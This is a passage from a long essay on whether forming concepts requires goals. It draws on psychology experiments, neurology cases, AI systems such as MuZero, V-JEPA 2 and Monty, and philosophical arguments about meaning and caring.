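In *Ad Hoc Categories* (1983), the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou studied categories that people make up to achieve a goal, such as things to save from a burning house. These might include children, pets, jewellery and photograph albums, which have little else in common. Ordinary categories follow properties that tend to occur together, as feathers, wings and beaks do in birds, but ad hoc categories group things regardless of these correlations.

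Barsalou found that people judge some members of an ad hoc category to be better examples than others, and that these differences are as large as in ordinary categories. But ad hoc categories were much less well established in memory. Their names called members to mind less strongly, and people who saw only a list of members had trouble working out the category. This was easier when they read a short story that supplied the goal, such as one about a man on the run from the Mafia.

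In a later study (1985), Barsalou examined what makes something a good example of a category. Resemblance to the other members mattered for ordinary categories, but it had no separate effect for categories such as foods to eat on a diet. A food was a better example of that category the closer it came to the ideal of having no calories and the more often people had met it as a diet food. Ideals also had some influence in ordinary categories, so goals may affect those too.

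These experiments show that a goal can create a category that no cluster of shared properties would suggest. However, someone deciding what to save from a fire already knows which things burn, like the fire-lighter in William James's example. A defender of the dependence view could reply that ordinary categories began the same way and became established through use, as "camping equipment" presumably did. Barsalou's results are compatible with this reply but don't test it, because his participants were adults who had known the ordinary categories for years.

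Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, make the broader claim that acting is always the ultimate purpose of modelling the world. When a vase breaks, a physicist could describe cracks spreading through countless molecules. At home, people say that the cat knocked it off the shelf, which is far more useful to anyone who wants to protect the next vase. Lange and Kording conclude that a causal model may depend on its user's goals. That is plausible for the model's level of detail. But they also list understanding for its own sake among human goals, and a goal that broad hardly favours one set of distinctions over another.

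### MuZero

Engineers have built systems whose internal models depend on reward by design. The best-known is MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays Go, chess, shogi and Atari video games. Its predecessor, AlphaZero, searched through future moves using an exact simulator of the game. MuZero instead learns its own model, which has three parts. A representation function *h* turns the current position *s* into a list of numbers, *z*⁰ = *h*(*s*). A dynamics function takes this list and a possible move, and outputs the next list, *z*¹, and a predicted reward. A prediction function estimates from any such list how good the position is and which move to choose. To plan, MuZero applies the dynamics function repeatedly, without consulting the real game.

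The training program compares this imagined play with a stretch of real play. Its loss, summed over *K* steps, is

*L* = Σ (reward error + value error + move error).

The target for the reward is the reward MuZero received. The target for the value is the sum of the next few rewards, with later ones counting for less, plus the search's estimate of the rewards after those. The target for the move is how often the search tried each option. No term in the loss measures how well the model reproduces the board or the screen, so *z* only needs to keep what helps predict the reward, the value and the move.

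The theory behind this is the value equivalence principle, which Christopher Grimm and colleagues introduced in 2020. The value of a position *s* under a policy is the average of

*r* + γ*V*(*s*′),

where *r* is the immediate reward, *V*(*s*′) is the value of the next position and γ is a number below 1 that discounts the future. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) defines two models as value-equivalent if they give the same average in every position, for every policy and every value function in a chosen set.

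Suppose pressing a button turns a lamp red or blue with equal probability, and both outcomes are worth 4 points. A model that always predicts red is wrong about the lamp half the time, but it gives the correct average value of 4. If red later becomes worth 6 points and blue 2, the true average is still 4, but the model now predicts 6. Value equivalence permits a small, inaccurate model as long as its errors don't affect value. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) compares the long-run values of whole policies and applies this version of the principle to MuZero. It proves that reducing a simplified form of MuZero's loss also reduces an upper bound on the model's errors about those values.

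He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested whether the model achieves this in practice. They trained 30 copies of MuZero to balance a pole on a cart, 30 to land a spacecraft and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. They compared the rewards that each model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards those actions earned. The predictions were very accurate over one or two steps, but the errors grew with the number of steps, even for sequences MuZero would typically choose. The errors were larger still for sequences it was unlikely to choose.

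This limited what MuZero could discover by planning. Its learned habits normally guide the search towards promising moves. When He and colleagues removed this guidance, planning with the learned model failed completely in the lander and in Breakout. It worked somewhat with the pole, but much worse than planning with an exact simulator. They also cite De Vries and colleagues, who found that the model's predicted transitions can drift far from the real ones, and Hamrick and colleagues, who found that in most domains a trained MuZero did about as well without planning.

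He and colleagues suspect that the model helps mainly by improving MuZero's estimates of values and moves, and less by letting it work out new strategies. They did not test board games. Reward may be only part of the cause of the models' errors, because these were worst on actions that were rare in the training data, and a model trained to predict the screen could have the same weakness. He and colleagues expect such a model to generalise better when data is scarce, because a picture provides more to learn from than a reward, but they leave this to future work.

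### When the reward changes

A reward can change which concepts a learner needs even when the data stay the same. Suppose a learner sees equal numbers of large red, large green, small red and small green fruits, and gets 1 point for picking a large one. It needs only two classes, large and small, to predict the reward. A second learner gets no reward and learns to fill in hidden parts of a video of the same fruits. This learner needs four classes, because both size and colour affect what the hidden parts look like.

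| Fruit | Reward-based class | Predictive class | Points when size pays | Points when red pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large red | 1 | A | 1 | 1 |
| Large green | 1 | B | 1 | 0 |
| Small red | 2 | C | 0 | 1 |
| Small green | 2 | D | 0 | 0 |

Now red fruits earn the point instead. Half of the fruits in each reward-based class are red, so the first learner can't do better than 50%, the same as guessing. It has to go back to the images and learn to represent colour. The second learner can try one fruit from each of its four classes and then choose correctly every time. Both learners had seen the same fruits, so their results differ only because they had reason to keep different information.

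Amir and colleagues similarly argue that representations optimised for reward may adapt badly even to a small change, such as moving the reward. They expect telic states to adapt better as long as the goal stays the same. In the fruit example, the goal itself changes, and the learner can redraw its telic states only if its experiences still include colour.

A learner that keeps every distinction needs four classes for two properties that each take two values, but 2²⁰, or just over a million, for 20 such properties. A learner that distinguishes only size still needs two, and a machine that will only ever sort fruit by size is better off with those two. A learner that predicts video from a black-and-white camera may also fail to distinguish red from green, as the reward-based learner did.

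A learner whose reward depended sometimes on size and sometimes on colour would also keep all four classes. Learning to meet enough different goals can therefore lead to the same concepts as learning to predict.

### Choosing how much detail to keep

Dai, Gopnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Is Worth Representing?*, propose that a learner should keep whatever helps it to reach many possible goals. They call their measure representational empowerment:

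max *I*(*U*; *Z*_T | *Z*₀).

Here *Z*₀ is the learner's current representation, *U* is a series of edits to it, such as adding or removing a distinction, and *Z*_T is the resulting representation. *I* is mutual information, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing the edits. The measure is high if the learner can reliably reach many different representations. In practice, Dai and colleagues count two representations as different only if they let the learner achieve different goals.

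In a test of this idea, 70 people had to discover how the temperature, colour and weight of some flasks affected one another. At each step, they changed one property of one flask and chose whether to see the results in coarse, medium or fine detail. Finer readings distinguished more values but were noisier. Afterwards, participants had to bring particular properties to target values. Medium detail was enough for this, and they had chosen it 43% of the time, compared with 38% for fine and 19% for coarse. Over the four tasks, the share of medium choices rose from 35% to 46%.

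People who chose medium detail more often also achieved more of the goals, but the correlation was weak (0.24) and doesn't establish that the choice of detail was the cause. Dai and colleagues therefore ran simulations in which they controlled how artificial learners chose their level of detail. They scored how well each learner recovered the true causal links in new tasks, where 1 is perfect. Learners that chose by representational empowerment scored 0.703, those that chose by expected information gain scored 0.425, and those that chose at random scored 0.376.

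So learners that took account of possible goals formed a more accurate picture of the facts. This is among the better evidence for the dependence view, because accuracy about causes was not one of the goals. However, the learners only chose among levels of detail that Dai and colleagues had supplied. The best choice also depended on the number of experiments. Even when coarse readings were the most reliable, learners with 1,000 experiments preferred fine ones, since they could average out the noise. With only 20 experiments, they chose coarse readings 59% of the time.

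In a third experiment, a language model invented the distinctions itself while it learned to solve puzzles in two grid worlds. It kept only the new distinctions and actions that made additional goals achievable. On new levels, it succeeded 47% of the time in one world and 48% in the other. A version that kept every reliable proposal succeeded 3% and 6% of the time, respectively.

One type of level required objects to end up next to each other, and every method succeeded less than 15% of the time on it. None of the goals the language model set itself in training involved a relation between two objects, so even if it had proposed the concept "next to", the concept would not have helped with any of them. A network trained to predict video of the same world might have kept the relation, because it affects where things appear in the picture.

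### Concepts first, goal later

In an example from Abel and Ho, a marathon runner already wants to avoid injury when she learns that stretching helps and adds it to her routine. V-JEPA 2, the successor to the video network that distinguished possible from impossible events, acquired knowledge first and a goal later.

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video, with no reward and no information about actions. They then froze its encoder and trained a second network, again without reward, on less than 62 hours of video from robot arms. The second network learned to predict how the encoder's representation will change if an arm makes a given movement.

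Only after this did the researchers supply a goal, in the form of a photograph of the desired result, such as a cup in a new place. The system then looks for a series of movements *a* that minimises

‖*p*(*f*(current image), *a*) − *f*(goal image)‖₁,

the distance between the outcome it predicts and the outcome in the photograph. It tries many random series, keeps the best and samples new ones close to them. After several rounds, it carries out the first movement, looks again and plans afresh.

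The researchers tested this on robot arms in two laboratories that had not contributed any training data. The system always reached a target position. It picked up a cup and put it in the right place 80% of the time, and a box 65% of the time. For these longer tasks, the researchers also gave it photographs of two intermediate stages. They had to try several camera positions before finding one that worked well.

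While it plans, the system has a goal in the strict sense. But the encoder had already learned to represent cups and positions, and the photograph changes none of its weights. This is strong evidence that a system can form usable abstractions first and receive a goal afterwards. As with the earlier networks, people's goals still shaped the training data, which included videos of robot arms that people steered through household tasks.

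Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed a design of this kind in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). A world model predicts what will happen, and a separate cost module scores how bad each predicted state is. Designers build the equivalents of pain or hunger into a fixed part of the cost module, while another part learns to estimate future costs. An actor module then searches for the actions with the lowest total cost. If engineers replaced the fixed part, the same world model could serve different goals.

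The separation isn't complete even in LeCun's design. A module called the configurator adjusts the other modules to the current task and can prime perception to pick out what is relevant. A goal therefore influences what the system attends to at a given moment, although the system could have learned to perceive those things before it had the goal.

### What a general agent must contain

The fruit example suggested that a learner with enough different goals would keep the same distinctions as a predictor. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a result of this kind in *General agents contain world models*. The term *world model* is used loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) applies it to video generators, learned simulators, and models that predict future observations and actions together. Richens and colleagues use it to mean an estimate of *P*(*s*′|*s*,*a*),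 the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′. MuZero's model doesn't have to meet this definition.

Their theorem is about agents that accept many different goals, each made up of up to *n* steps in a given order. An agent has a failure rate δ if its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Anyone who can observe what such an agent does when given various goals can work out the probabilities *P* to within

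√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

For a probability of 0.7, goals of 101 steps and a failure rate of 10%, the error is at most about 0.07. It shrinks as the goals get longer.

In the proof, an observer gives an agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways. Suppose the agent is a robot pressing a sticky switch that works 70% of the time. It can turn left first and then get at most *r* successes in ten presses, or turn right first and then get more than *r*. Turning right is better if *r* is 6, because it succeeds 65% of the time, but turning left is better if *r* is 7, at 62%. A perfect agent therefore changes its first move when *r* goes from 6 to 7, and the observer can infer that the switch works between about 65% and 74% of the time. With 100 presses, the range narrows to between 69.4% and 70.4%.

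Richens and colleagues also show that agents with only immediate goals need no such model. To make something happen in the next step, an agent only has to know which action is most likely to do it, not how likely that is. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the main theorem to agents that act partly at random or can't observe everything, and shows that a smaller range of goals is enough.

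The theorem shows that the agent's behaviour contains the information. Richens and colleagues say it doesn't show whether the agent uses that information to plan, or what the agent knows in any deeper sense. The theorem also takes the states as given. A robot whose states are "switch on" and "switch off" already has that distinction, and the theorem concerns only what the robot must learn about moving between them.

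It doesn't follow that anything with a world model also has goals, which is the converse that the dependence view would need. A taxi driver who can take passengers anywhere in a city must know its streets, but a street map contains the same information and has no goals. A printed table of the probabilities *P*(*s*′|*s*,*a*) would also be a perfect world model by Richens and colleagues' definition. They mention proposals for passive oracles, which would essentially be world models without an agent. They also note that an agent might have learned a good model but plan so badly that it fails at most of its goals. Their method might then fail to recover the model from the agent's behaviour, but a probe of its internal activity could still find it.

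## Learning without reward and without acting

From the 1920s to the 1950s, psychologists argued over whether an animal can learn about its surroundings before it has a use for what it learns. Behaviourists such as Clark Hull held that an animal learns a response only when a reward follows it. Edward Tolman thought that rats learn the layout of a place simply by moving about in it, and that a reward gives them a reason to use what they know.

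### Rats in an empty maze

In 1930, Tolman and Charles Honzik ran hungry rats through a maze of 14 T-shaped junctions, once a day for 17 days. At each junction, one arm led onward and the other was a dead end, and entering a dead end counted as an error. One group always found food at the end of the maze, another never did, and a third found food only from the eleventh day on.

The rats that always found food made steadily fewer errors. Those that never found any improved only a little, as the chart in Macmillan's *Latent Learning* shows. The third group did about as badly as the unfed rats through day 11. On day 12, after a single meal in the maze, its errors fell to the level of the rats that had always found food, or slightly lower. One meal can hardly have taught the rats 14 correct turns, so they had probably learned much of the route before they found any food there. Psychologists call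 this latent learning.

However, the unfed rats may have had other rewards. *Tell me why*, a 2024 paper on episodic memory, suggests that getting out of the maze was a small reward in itself. *Aprendizaje sin reforzamiento*, Croake's 1973 review of the early experiments, describes a test in which Kenneth MacCorquodale and Paul Meehl let hungry rats explore a maze with no food or water in it. After two days, the rats already tended to avoid the blind alleys. MacCorquodale and Meehl concluded that escaping from a blind alley is rewarding.

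Other experimenters tried to remove these rewards. In 1940, Buxton let rats spend three nights in an empty maze, putting them in and taking them out at various points so that they would not connect release with any one place. He then let each hungry rat eat a few bites in the food box and moved it to the start. The rats that had explored the maze did better than chance, and better than inexperienced rats, at finding their way back to the food. Kenneth Spence and Ronald Lippitt removed hunger and thirst instead. They let rats eat and drink their fill before exploring a Y-shaped maze with food in one arm and water in the other. When later made hungry or thirsty, the rats chose the correct arm more often than chance. But when the experimenters swapped the rats' needs the next day, the rats did not switch arms.

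Some experiments found no latent learning, including Howard Kendler's similar test with 12 rats. Croake concludes that latent learning occurs in well-controlled experiments, but he explains several failures by details such as dry food in place of wet mash, and such explanations are easy to find after the results are known. Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, reviewed 48 introductory textbooks and counted it as an error to claim that these experiments prove unequivocally that reinforcement is unnecessary.

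That verdict on reward seems fair, but the evidence that animals can learn without desire is even weaker. Tolman and Honzik's rats were hungry the whole time, and even a well-fed rat may be curious or nervous. The better experiments do suggest that an animal can learn where things are without wanting them at the time, since a rat that had just drunk its fill had little reason to care which arm of the maze held the water.

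Tolman's claim that rats form a map goes further than latent learning, since a rat could know a set of corridors without knowing how they are arranged. In 1946, he and his colleagues trained 56 rats on a winding route to food, blocked it, and tested whether they would take a direct path they had never used. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (2026), a meta-analysis of such tests, reports poor replicability and little evidence that rats take the shortcut.

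### Learning a layout before the reward arrives

Menezes, Zeng and Cheng (2026), in *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*, modelled latent learning with a method that keeps the layout of a maze apart from the rewards in it. For every two places *s* and *s*′, the learner estimates *M*(*s*,*s*′), the number of visits to *s*′ it can expect after starting from *s*, with later visits counting for less. Leaving out the choice of action, the learner updates its estimate after each step from *s* to a neighbouring place *n* by the rule

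*M*(*s*,*s*′) ← *M*(*s*,*s*′) + α[1(*s*=*s*′) + γ*M*(*n*,*s*′) − *M*(*s*,*s*′)],

where 1(*s*=*s*′) is 1 if the two places are the same and 0 otherwise, α is the step size, and γ is the discount for later visits. Reward does not appear in the rule. It enters only when the learner works out how good a place is:

*V*(*s*) = Σ *M*(*s*,*s*′)*R*(*s*′), summed over all places *s*′,

where *R*(*s*′) is the reward at *s*′.

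Suppose a rat always walks along a corridor from A to B to C, where its run ends, and γ is 0.9. Starting from A, the expected discounted visits to A, B and C are 1, 0.9 and 0.81. Without a reward, every place has a value of zero. If an experimenter puts a reward of 5 in C, the value of A becomes 0.81 × 5, or 4.05. If the experimenter moves the reward to B, the value of A becomes 0.9 × 5, or 4.5. The rat can reuse what it learned about the corridor and only has to learn where the reward is.

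In the simulations, learners that had first explored for 50 trials without reward found a newly introduced reward faster than learners that had not explored. Exploration helped most when each trial had ended at the place that later held the reward. Karn and Munn had found the same pattern in rats.

The rule contains no reward, but the values in *M* depend on where the learner goes, so a motive that changes its route will change what it learns, as with the children's head cameras. The model also starts with the places already distinguished, so it shows how a learner could connect places without reward, but not how it could come to recognise them.

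### Words in a stream of syllables

Infants can find groupings in speech without a reward for finding them. In 1996, Jenny Saffran, Richard Aslin and Elissa Newport played two minutes of synthetic speech to eight-month-olds. It consisted of four invented words, *pabiku*, *tibudo*, *golatu* and *daropi*, repeated in random order in a flat voice with no pauses. The only clue to where one word ended and the next began was how well each syllable predicted the one after it,

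*P*(next syllable | present syllable) = (times the pair occurs) / (times the present syllable occurs).

Within a word this probability was 1, because *bi* always followed *pa*. At the end of a word it was about 1/3, because any of the three other words could come next.

The researchers then repeated single items over a loudspeaker and measured how long the infants listened. Some items were words, and others were sequences that crossed a word boundary, such as *tudaro*, which joins the end of *golatu* to the start of *daropi*. The infants listened to the words for 6.77 seconds on average and to the other sequences for 7.60 seconds. Infants often listen longer to what is less familiar, so the difference suggests that they had picked out the words. The words had also occurred more often than the other sequences, which might have explained the result. But in a 1998 study the same researchers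 made the two equally frequent, and infants still told them apart.

Nobody rewarded the infants, though they may have been interested in the voice. In 2009, Tuomas Teinonen and colleagues reduced this possibility by playing a similar stream to sleeping newborns, who seem unlikely to have been pursuing any goal. The newborns' brain responses to a syllable still differed according to its position in a word.

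A meaningless string of syllables can help a child learn a concept, though it is not yet one itself. In a 2007 study by Katharine Graf Estes and colleagues, 17-month-olds heard a stream of meaningless syllables and were then taught names for unfamiliar objects. They learned a name if it had been a word in the stream, but not if it had crossed a boundary between words. The groupings they had formed without reward therefore helped them learn names later.

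### People who no longer start anything

A healthy infant or rat always has some motives, so experiments of this kind cannot completely remove motivation. Brain damage sometimes comes closer to doing so. In 1984, the neurologist Dominique Laplane and colleagues described three patients who had almost stopped acting on their own initiative after recovering from poisoning that damaged the brain. They had few or no problems with movement. Scans showed damage on both sides of the brain to the basal ganglia, deep structures closely involved in learning from reward. Neurologists call the condition auto-activation deficit, athymhormia or psychic akinesia.

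Laplane and Bruno Dubois later described a patient who stood for 45 minutes with his hands on a lawnmower, unable to begin. He started as soon as his son told him to move. Patients with the condition often say that their minds are empty when nobody is talking to them, so they seem to stop initiating thoughts as well as actions. But when someone prompts them, they can answer questions and work through problems. Laplane and colleagues found that the three patients had normal intellectual abilities. But in a series of eight patients published in 1989, some did normally on intelligence tests while others had trouble with memory, attention or planning.

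Some of these patients can still use concepts normally when tested, even though they have lost the drive that comes from within. This counts against the claim that a thinker must have desires of its own. The evidence hardly affects the claim that thinking needs some sort of goal, however, because the examiner's question gives the patient a task, which the patient carries out.

The patients probably also still assign value to things. In 2008, Liane Schmidt and colleagues asked patients to squeeze a grip for money. The patients squeezed harder when told to, but unlike healthy people, they did not squeeze harder when more money was at stake. Their skin still responded more strongly to larger sums. They apparently registered the value of the money, but it did not lead them to make more effort.

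A more basic limitation is that these people learned what lawnmowers and money are many years before their illness, while their drives were intact. Their cases show that a person can keep using concepts after losing most self-started motivation, but forming concepts may still require it. Someone who lacked it from birth would be a better test, but a newborn who never sought food or attention would be unlikely to survive without intensive care and would be hard to teach or examine.

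### Good reasoning and bad decisions

The neurologist Antonio Damasio studied a patient, Elliot, whose surgeons had removed a brain tumour and damaged tissue from the lower part of his frontal lobes. Elliot still scored well on intelligence tests after the operation, but he lost his job, his savings and his marriage through bad decisions. In the laboratory, he could list many ways of handling a social problem and say what each would lead to, but he said he still wouldn't know what to do.

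When Elliot had to sort a client's documents at work, he might spend an afternoon deciding whether to sort them by date, size or relevance to the case. He had all of these categories and could apply any of them, but he couldn't settle on one. This fits William James's view that interests determine which concept a person uses, but it also suggests that the concepts remain available when interests fail to guide the choice.

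Damasio's explanation, the somatic marker hypothesis, is that feelings from the body normally mark options as good or bad before a person has finished reasoning about them. Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues tested it in 1994 with a card game in which players chose from four decks. Two decks paid $100 a card but produced a net loss of $250 over ten cards, while the other two paid $50 a card and produced a net gain of $250. Healthy players gradually moved to the safer decks, but patients with damage like Elliot's kept returning to the risky ones.

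This explanation has drawn serious criticism. In 2004, Tiago Maia and James McClelland questioned healthy players in more detail and found that most of those who chose well could already say which decks were better, so an unconscious bodily signal may not be needed. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah noted that the risky decks begin with several wins, so a player first learns to prefer them and then has to reverse that preference. When they rearranged the cards so that the losses came early, patients did about as well as healthy people. The patients may therefore have done poorly in the original game because they had trouble changing a learned preference.

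These criticisms concern why the patients decide badly, not what they know. But like the patients with auto-activation deficit, Elliot had acquired his concepts before he fell ill. In 1999, Steven Anderson, Damasio and colleagues reported on two adults whose frontal lobes had been damaged before they were 16 months old. Both had normal basic mental abilities, so they had evidently learned most ordinary concepts, but they decided badly and responded weakly to the prospect of punishment. Unlike people injured as adults, they also reasoned poorly about social and moral questions.

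The two cases suggest that a child may need normal emotional responses to learn concepts such as fairness, even if the same child can learn what a chair is without them. This limited version of the dependence view is plausible, but it rests on only two people, both of whom had desires. Their frontal damage may also have disrupted their moral learning in another way, such as by making it hard for them to learn from correction.

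### Kittens in a carousel

Some people who accept that learning doesn't need reward still think it needs action. Their most famous evidence is a 1963 experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein, who raised pairs of kittens in the dark except for three hours a day in a striped cylinder. One kitten in each pair walked around a central post, connected by a bar to a small gondola that carried the other. Both kittens moved along much the same path and saw much the same stripes, but only the walking kitten produced the movement.

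In later tests, the kittens that had done the walking blinked at an approaching object and stretched out their paws when lowered towards a surface. On a visual cliff, a sheet of glass over a shallow drop on one side and a deep one on the other, they stepped down on the shallow side. The kittens that had ridden generally failed these tests, but they passed after two days of moving freely in a lit room.

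Held and Hein's experiment does not establish that kittens need an active role in movement to develop normal vision, although *Thousand-Brains Systems* (Leadholm, Clay and colleagues, 2025) cites it for that claim. Every test required a suitable movement, so a kitten that could see the drop would still fail if it hadn't learned to connect what it saw with where to put its feet. Held and Hein themselves wrote about visually guided behaviour, and the kittens that had been moved passively could still follow a moving object with their eyes.

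The riders may also have paid little attention to hours of passing stripes. In 1988, Richard Walk and colleagues reported that kittens unable to walk about could still learn to avoid the deep side if they had watched moving objects that held their attention. If this is right, the riders lacked something interesting to watch. This explanation weakens the case that learning requires action, but it partly supports the dependence view, because attention may depend on interest.

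In 1962, Eric Lenneberg described an eight-year-old boy who had never been able to speak but understood English well. The boy had therefore learned what words mean without saying them, though he could act in other ways.

### What watching cannot reveal

Action has a clearer advantage in learning about causes. Suppose a control panel has two lights, X and Y. Each is on half of the time, and they match 80% of the time. Writing 1 for on and 0 for off, the four possible combinations have these probabilities:

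*P*(1,1) = 0.4, *P*(0,0) = 0.4, *P*(1,0) = 0.1, *P*(0,1) = 0.1.

X may come on at random and Y copy it with 80% reliability, Y may come on at random and X copy it, or a hidden switch may control both. All three arrangements produce the same four probabilities, so watching the panel for longer would not help anyone tell them apart.

Suppose someone overrides the wiring and turns X on. If X causes Y, Y will be on 80% of the time. If Y causes X, forcing X on has no effect on Y, which will still be on 50% of the time.

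| Arrangement | Lights match when watched | Y is on after someone turns X on |
|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | 80% | 80% |
| Y causes X | 80% | 50% |
| A hidden switch controls both | 80% | 50% |

In 20 attempts, Y should come on about 16 times in the first arrangement and about 10 times in the other two. Turning Y on and checking X would then distinguish between those two.

In the notation for this distinction, *P*(*Y*|*X*=1) is the chance of Y among the cases in which X happens to be on, and *P*(*Y*|do(*X*=1)) is the chance of Y when someone sets X to on. In Lange and Kording's example, the students who spend the least time on problem sets tend to get the highest grades, but telling struggling students to work less would be a mistake, because more able students both finish sooner and do better. They stress that more data of the same kind can't correct the mistake, and that a learner needs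 either background knowledge or data from interventions.

Watching can sometimes give evidence about the direction of cause. If X regularly lights up a second before Y, Y probably isn't the cause. When quantities vary continuously, statisticians can sometimes infer the direction from how the noise is distributed, if certain assumptions hold. The two lights are also an extreme case, because the observer sees nothing else that could help.

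More importantly for the dependence view, the change to X has to come from outside the normal wiring, but it doesn't have to come from a desire. A timer that overrides the wiring and sets X at random would produce the same evidence, as would a child hitting the panel with a spoon. The observer can learn the direction of cause from either, as long as it can tell when X was set from outside.

### Learning to experiment by watching

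A learner can also pick up how to experiment from someone else. In *Passive Learning of Active Causal Strategies in Agents and Language Models* (2023), Andrew Lampinen and colleagues trained a network to imitate records of an expert working with small systems of linked variables. In each record, the expert first changed variables to find out what affected what, then used the results to push a target variable as high as possible. The network took no actions of its own during training.

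Lampinen and colleagues then let the network act on systems containing causal links that had never appeared in the records. It ran its own experiments, found the new links and used them. A language model trained to predict the next word could do something similar when its prompt included a few examples, particularly if they explained the reasoning. So a machine can learn from passive data how to investigate causes, although it still has to intervene to find out how a new system works.

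The expert in those records was pursuing a goal, and the network learned to imitate that pursuit along with the experiments. The result shows that a network can learn the strategy without having acted itself, but not that it could have learned it from data that nobody produced in pursuit of a goal. V-JEPA 2 had similar help from the people who steered the robot arms in its recordings.

Learning from text also passes on human habits. In 2025, Anthony GX-Chen and colleagues gave language models a task that psychologists use with children, in which certain objects switch on a machine. The models could experiment by placing objects on the machine. They did well when any one of the right objects was enough to switch it on, but much worse when it took two of them together. Adults show a similar bias. The models could try any combination of objects, so an inability to act can't explain their difficulty.

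### Moving without wanting

The Thousand Brains Project, which grew out of Jeff Hawkins's theory of the brain, has built a system called Monty that learns by moving but receives no reward. In the paper *The Thousand Brains Project*, Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins (2024) consider movement necessary because each of Monty's sensors covers only a small patch of the world. Monty therefore has to gather an object's features one after another, as a person does when identifying a coffee cup with one fingertip.

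Leadholm and colleagues tested Monty on 77 simulated household objects. At each step, it recorded the colour and orientation of a small patch of surface, together with the patch's position on the object. It worked out the position from the previous one,

*x*ₜ = *x*ₜ₋₁ + *v*ₜ,

where *v*ₜ is how far the sensed point has moved, measured in a coordinate system fixed to the object. A mug is then a set of features at particular distances from one another. This matters because a single curved patch could belong to either a mug or a bowl.

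While learning, the version of Monty that works like an eye scanned each object in a fixed spiral. The version that works like a finger followed the surface, and built-in rules steered it towards strongly curved parts such as a rim. Neither chose its path to bring about an outcome it represented. After learning from 14 orientations of each object, the eye-like version recognised 98.6% of the objects in familiar orientations and 93.0% in new ones. When the researchers also added noise and made every surface the same blue, it still recognised 73.1%.

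Goals in the strict sense appear when Monty has to recognise something. If its two best guesses are a mug and a soup can, it lines up its two models and looks for the point on the mug that is farthest from any point on the can:

*i*\* = argmaxᵢ minⱼ ‖*x*ᵢ(mug) − *x*ⱼ(can)‖.

The walls nearly coincide, so the formula picks a point on the handle. Monty then represents a position from which its sensor would see that point and moves the sensor there. This is a goal, but a very limited one, and Monty sets it using models it already has. During learning, Monty calculates position only from the sensor's displacement, regardless of who caused it. If an engineer dragged the sensor over the mug along the same path, Monty would store the same model. It would therefore learn better from being moved passively than the kitten in the gondola did.

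The test doesn't show that Monty forms concepts on its own. Leadholm and colleagues gave it each object's identity and orientation during learning, so people supplied the grouping. It also learned 77 particular objects rather than kinds, such as mugs in general. Clay and colleagues list learning kinds among the abilities they want the system to have. Without labels, Monty would have to determine whether an object was new or familiar before adding to a model, and at that stage the goals it uses for recognition could affect what it learns. Those goals mainly save time, however, since the eye-like sensor can also collect evidence by moving at random over the surface, turning back only when it runs off the edge.

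## Whether meaning requires that something matter to the system

When Monty takes a soup can for a mug, its makers can tell because they labelled both objects. Some philosophers doubt that there would be any mistake without the makers. Their reasoning draws on several writers, not all of whom defended every step. It is roughly this:

1. A concept can be misapplied, so something must determine which uses of it are correct.
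2. The things that trigger a state don't determine this. Some uses have to count as successes for the system and others as failures.
3. Nothing counts as a success or a failure for a system unless something matters to it.
4. Nothing matters to a computer.

If all four claims are true, a computer has patterns of activity but no concepts. Better performance would not change this, because even a network that identified every cat would be correct only by its makers' standards. Tests of whether a network uses a feature therefore can't show by themselves whether it has concepts.

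### A detector that is never wrong

Suppose a unit in a network becomes active when a camera shows a cat, and also when it shows a fox at dusk. If the unit represents whatever activates it, then it represents cats-or-foxes-at-dusk and was right about the fox, though it seems natural to say that it represents cats and got the fox wrong. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. *The Concept of Representation in ML* explains Jerry Fodor's argument that causes alone don't determine what a state represents. Choosing the most frequent cause doesn't solve the problem either, because in a house with one cat and a dozen furry cushions, the cushions might activate the unit more often than the cat does.

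*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) holds that representation requires the possibility of error. It describes a hypothetical network that carries out the steps of a simple circuit almost perfectly but treats two inputs as the same when the circuit would distinguish them. The network can naturally be said to misrepresent the two inputs, and this may help explain why it gives the wrong label. The notion of error can therefore help explain a machine's behavior. But the label is wrong by the standard of a task that researchers chose, so the example doesn't show that the network could be wrong by a standard of its own.

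John Haugeland thought that people can be wrong on their own account because they care. In 1979, he wrote that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". *The Prospects for AI*, a set of Lancaster University course notes, links this remark to stories about guilt, shame and embarrassment. According to the notes, a translator has to understand what is embarrassing about such a story to translate it properly, and only someone whose sense of self can suffer in this way would understand. Language models now translate fluently, so either translation requires less than Haugeland supposed, or the feelings people have recorded in text can substitute for the translator's own.

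In later work, Haugeland tied caring more closely to error. He argued that a thinker must refuse to accept impossible results. If an astronomer's instruments show a planet in two places at once, she checks the instruments or doubts her theory. A machine that printed both positions and carried on would not be judging where the planet was.

*Haugeland's understanding* (2025) contrasts two views of how caring relates to understanding. On the additive view, a creature has a neutral ability to understand, and caring is added to it. On the transformative view, which the article attributes to Haugeland, caring changes what understanding is, so there is no neutral ability that a machine could have without caring. The separation view is additive. The brain-damaged patients who lost their drive but could still reason fit the additive view better, although a defender of the transformative view could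 reply that they had once cared about things.

### Needs and perishable bodies

Hubert Dreyfus argued in the 1970s that needs already matter when a mind picks out the relevant facts. Someone betting on a horse usually considers its age, jockey and past results, but on a particular day the decisive fact might be that the horse is allergic to a plant near the track, or that the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. No programmer could list every such fact and write a rule for when it counts. Dreyfus thought that people don't need a list because their needs and purposes shape, from the start, what counts as an object and what is important about it.

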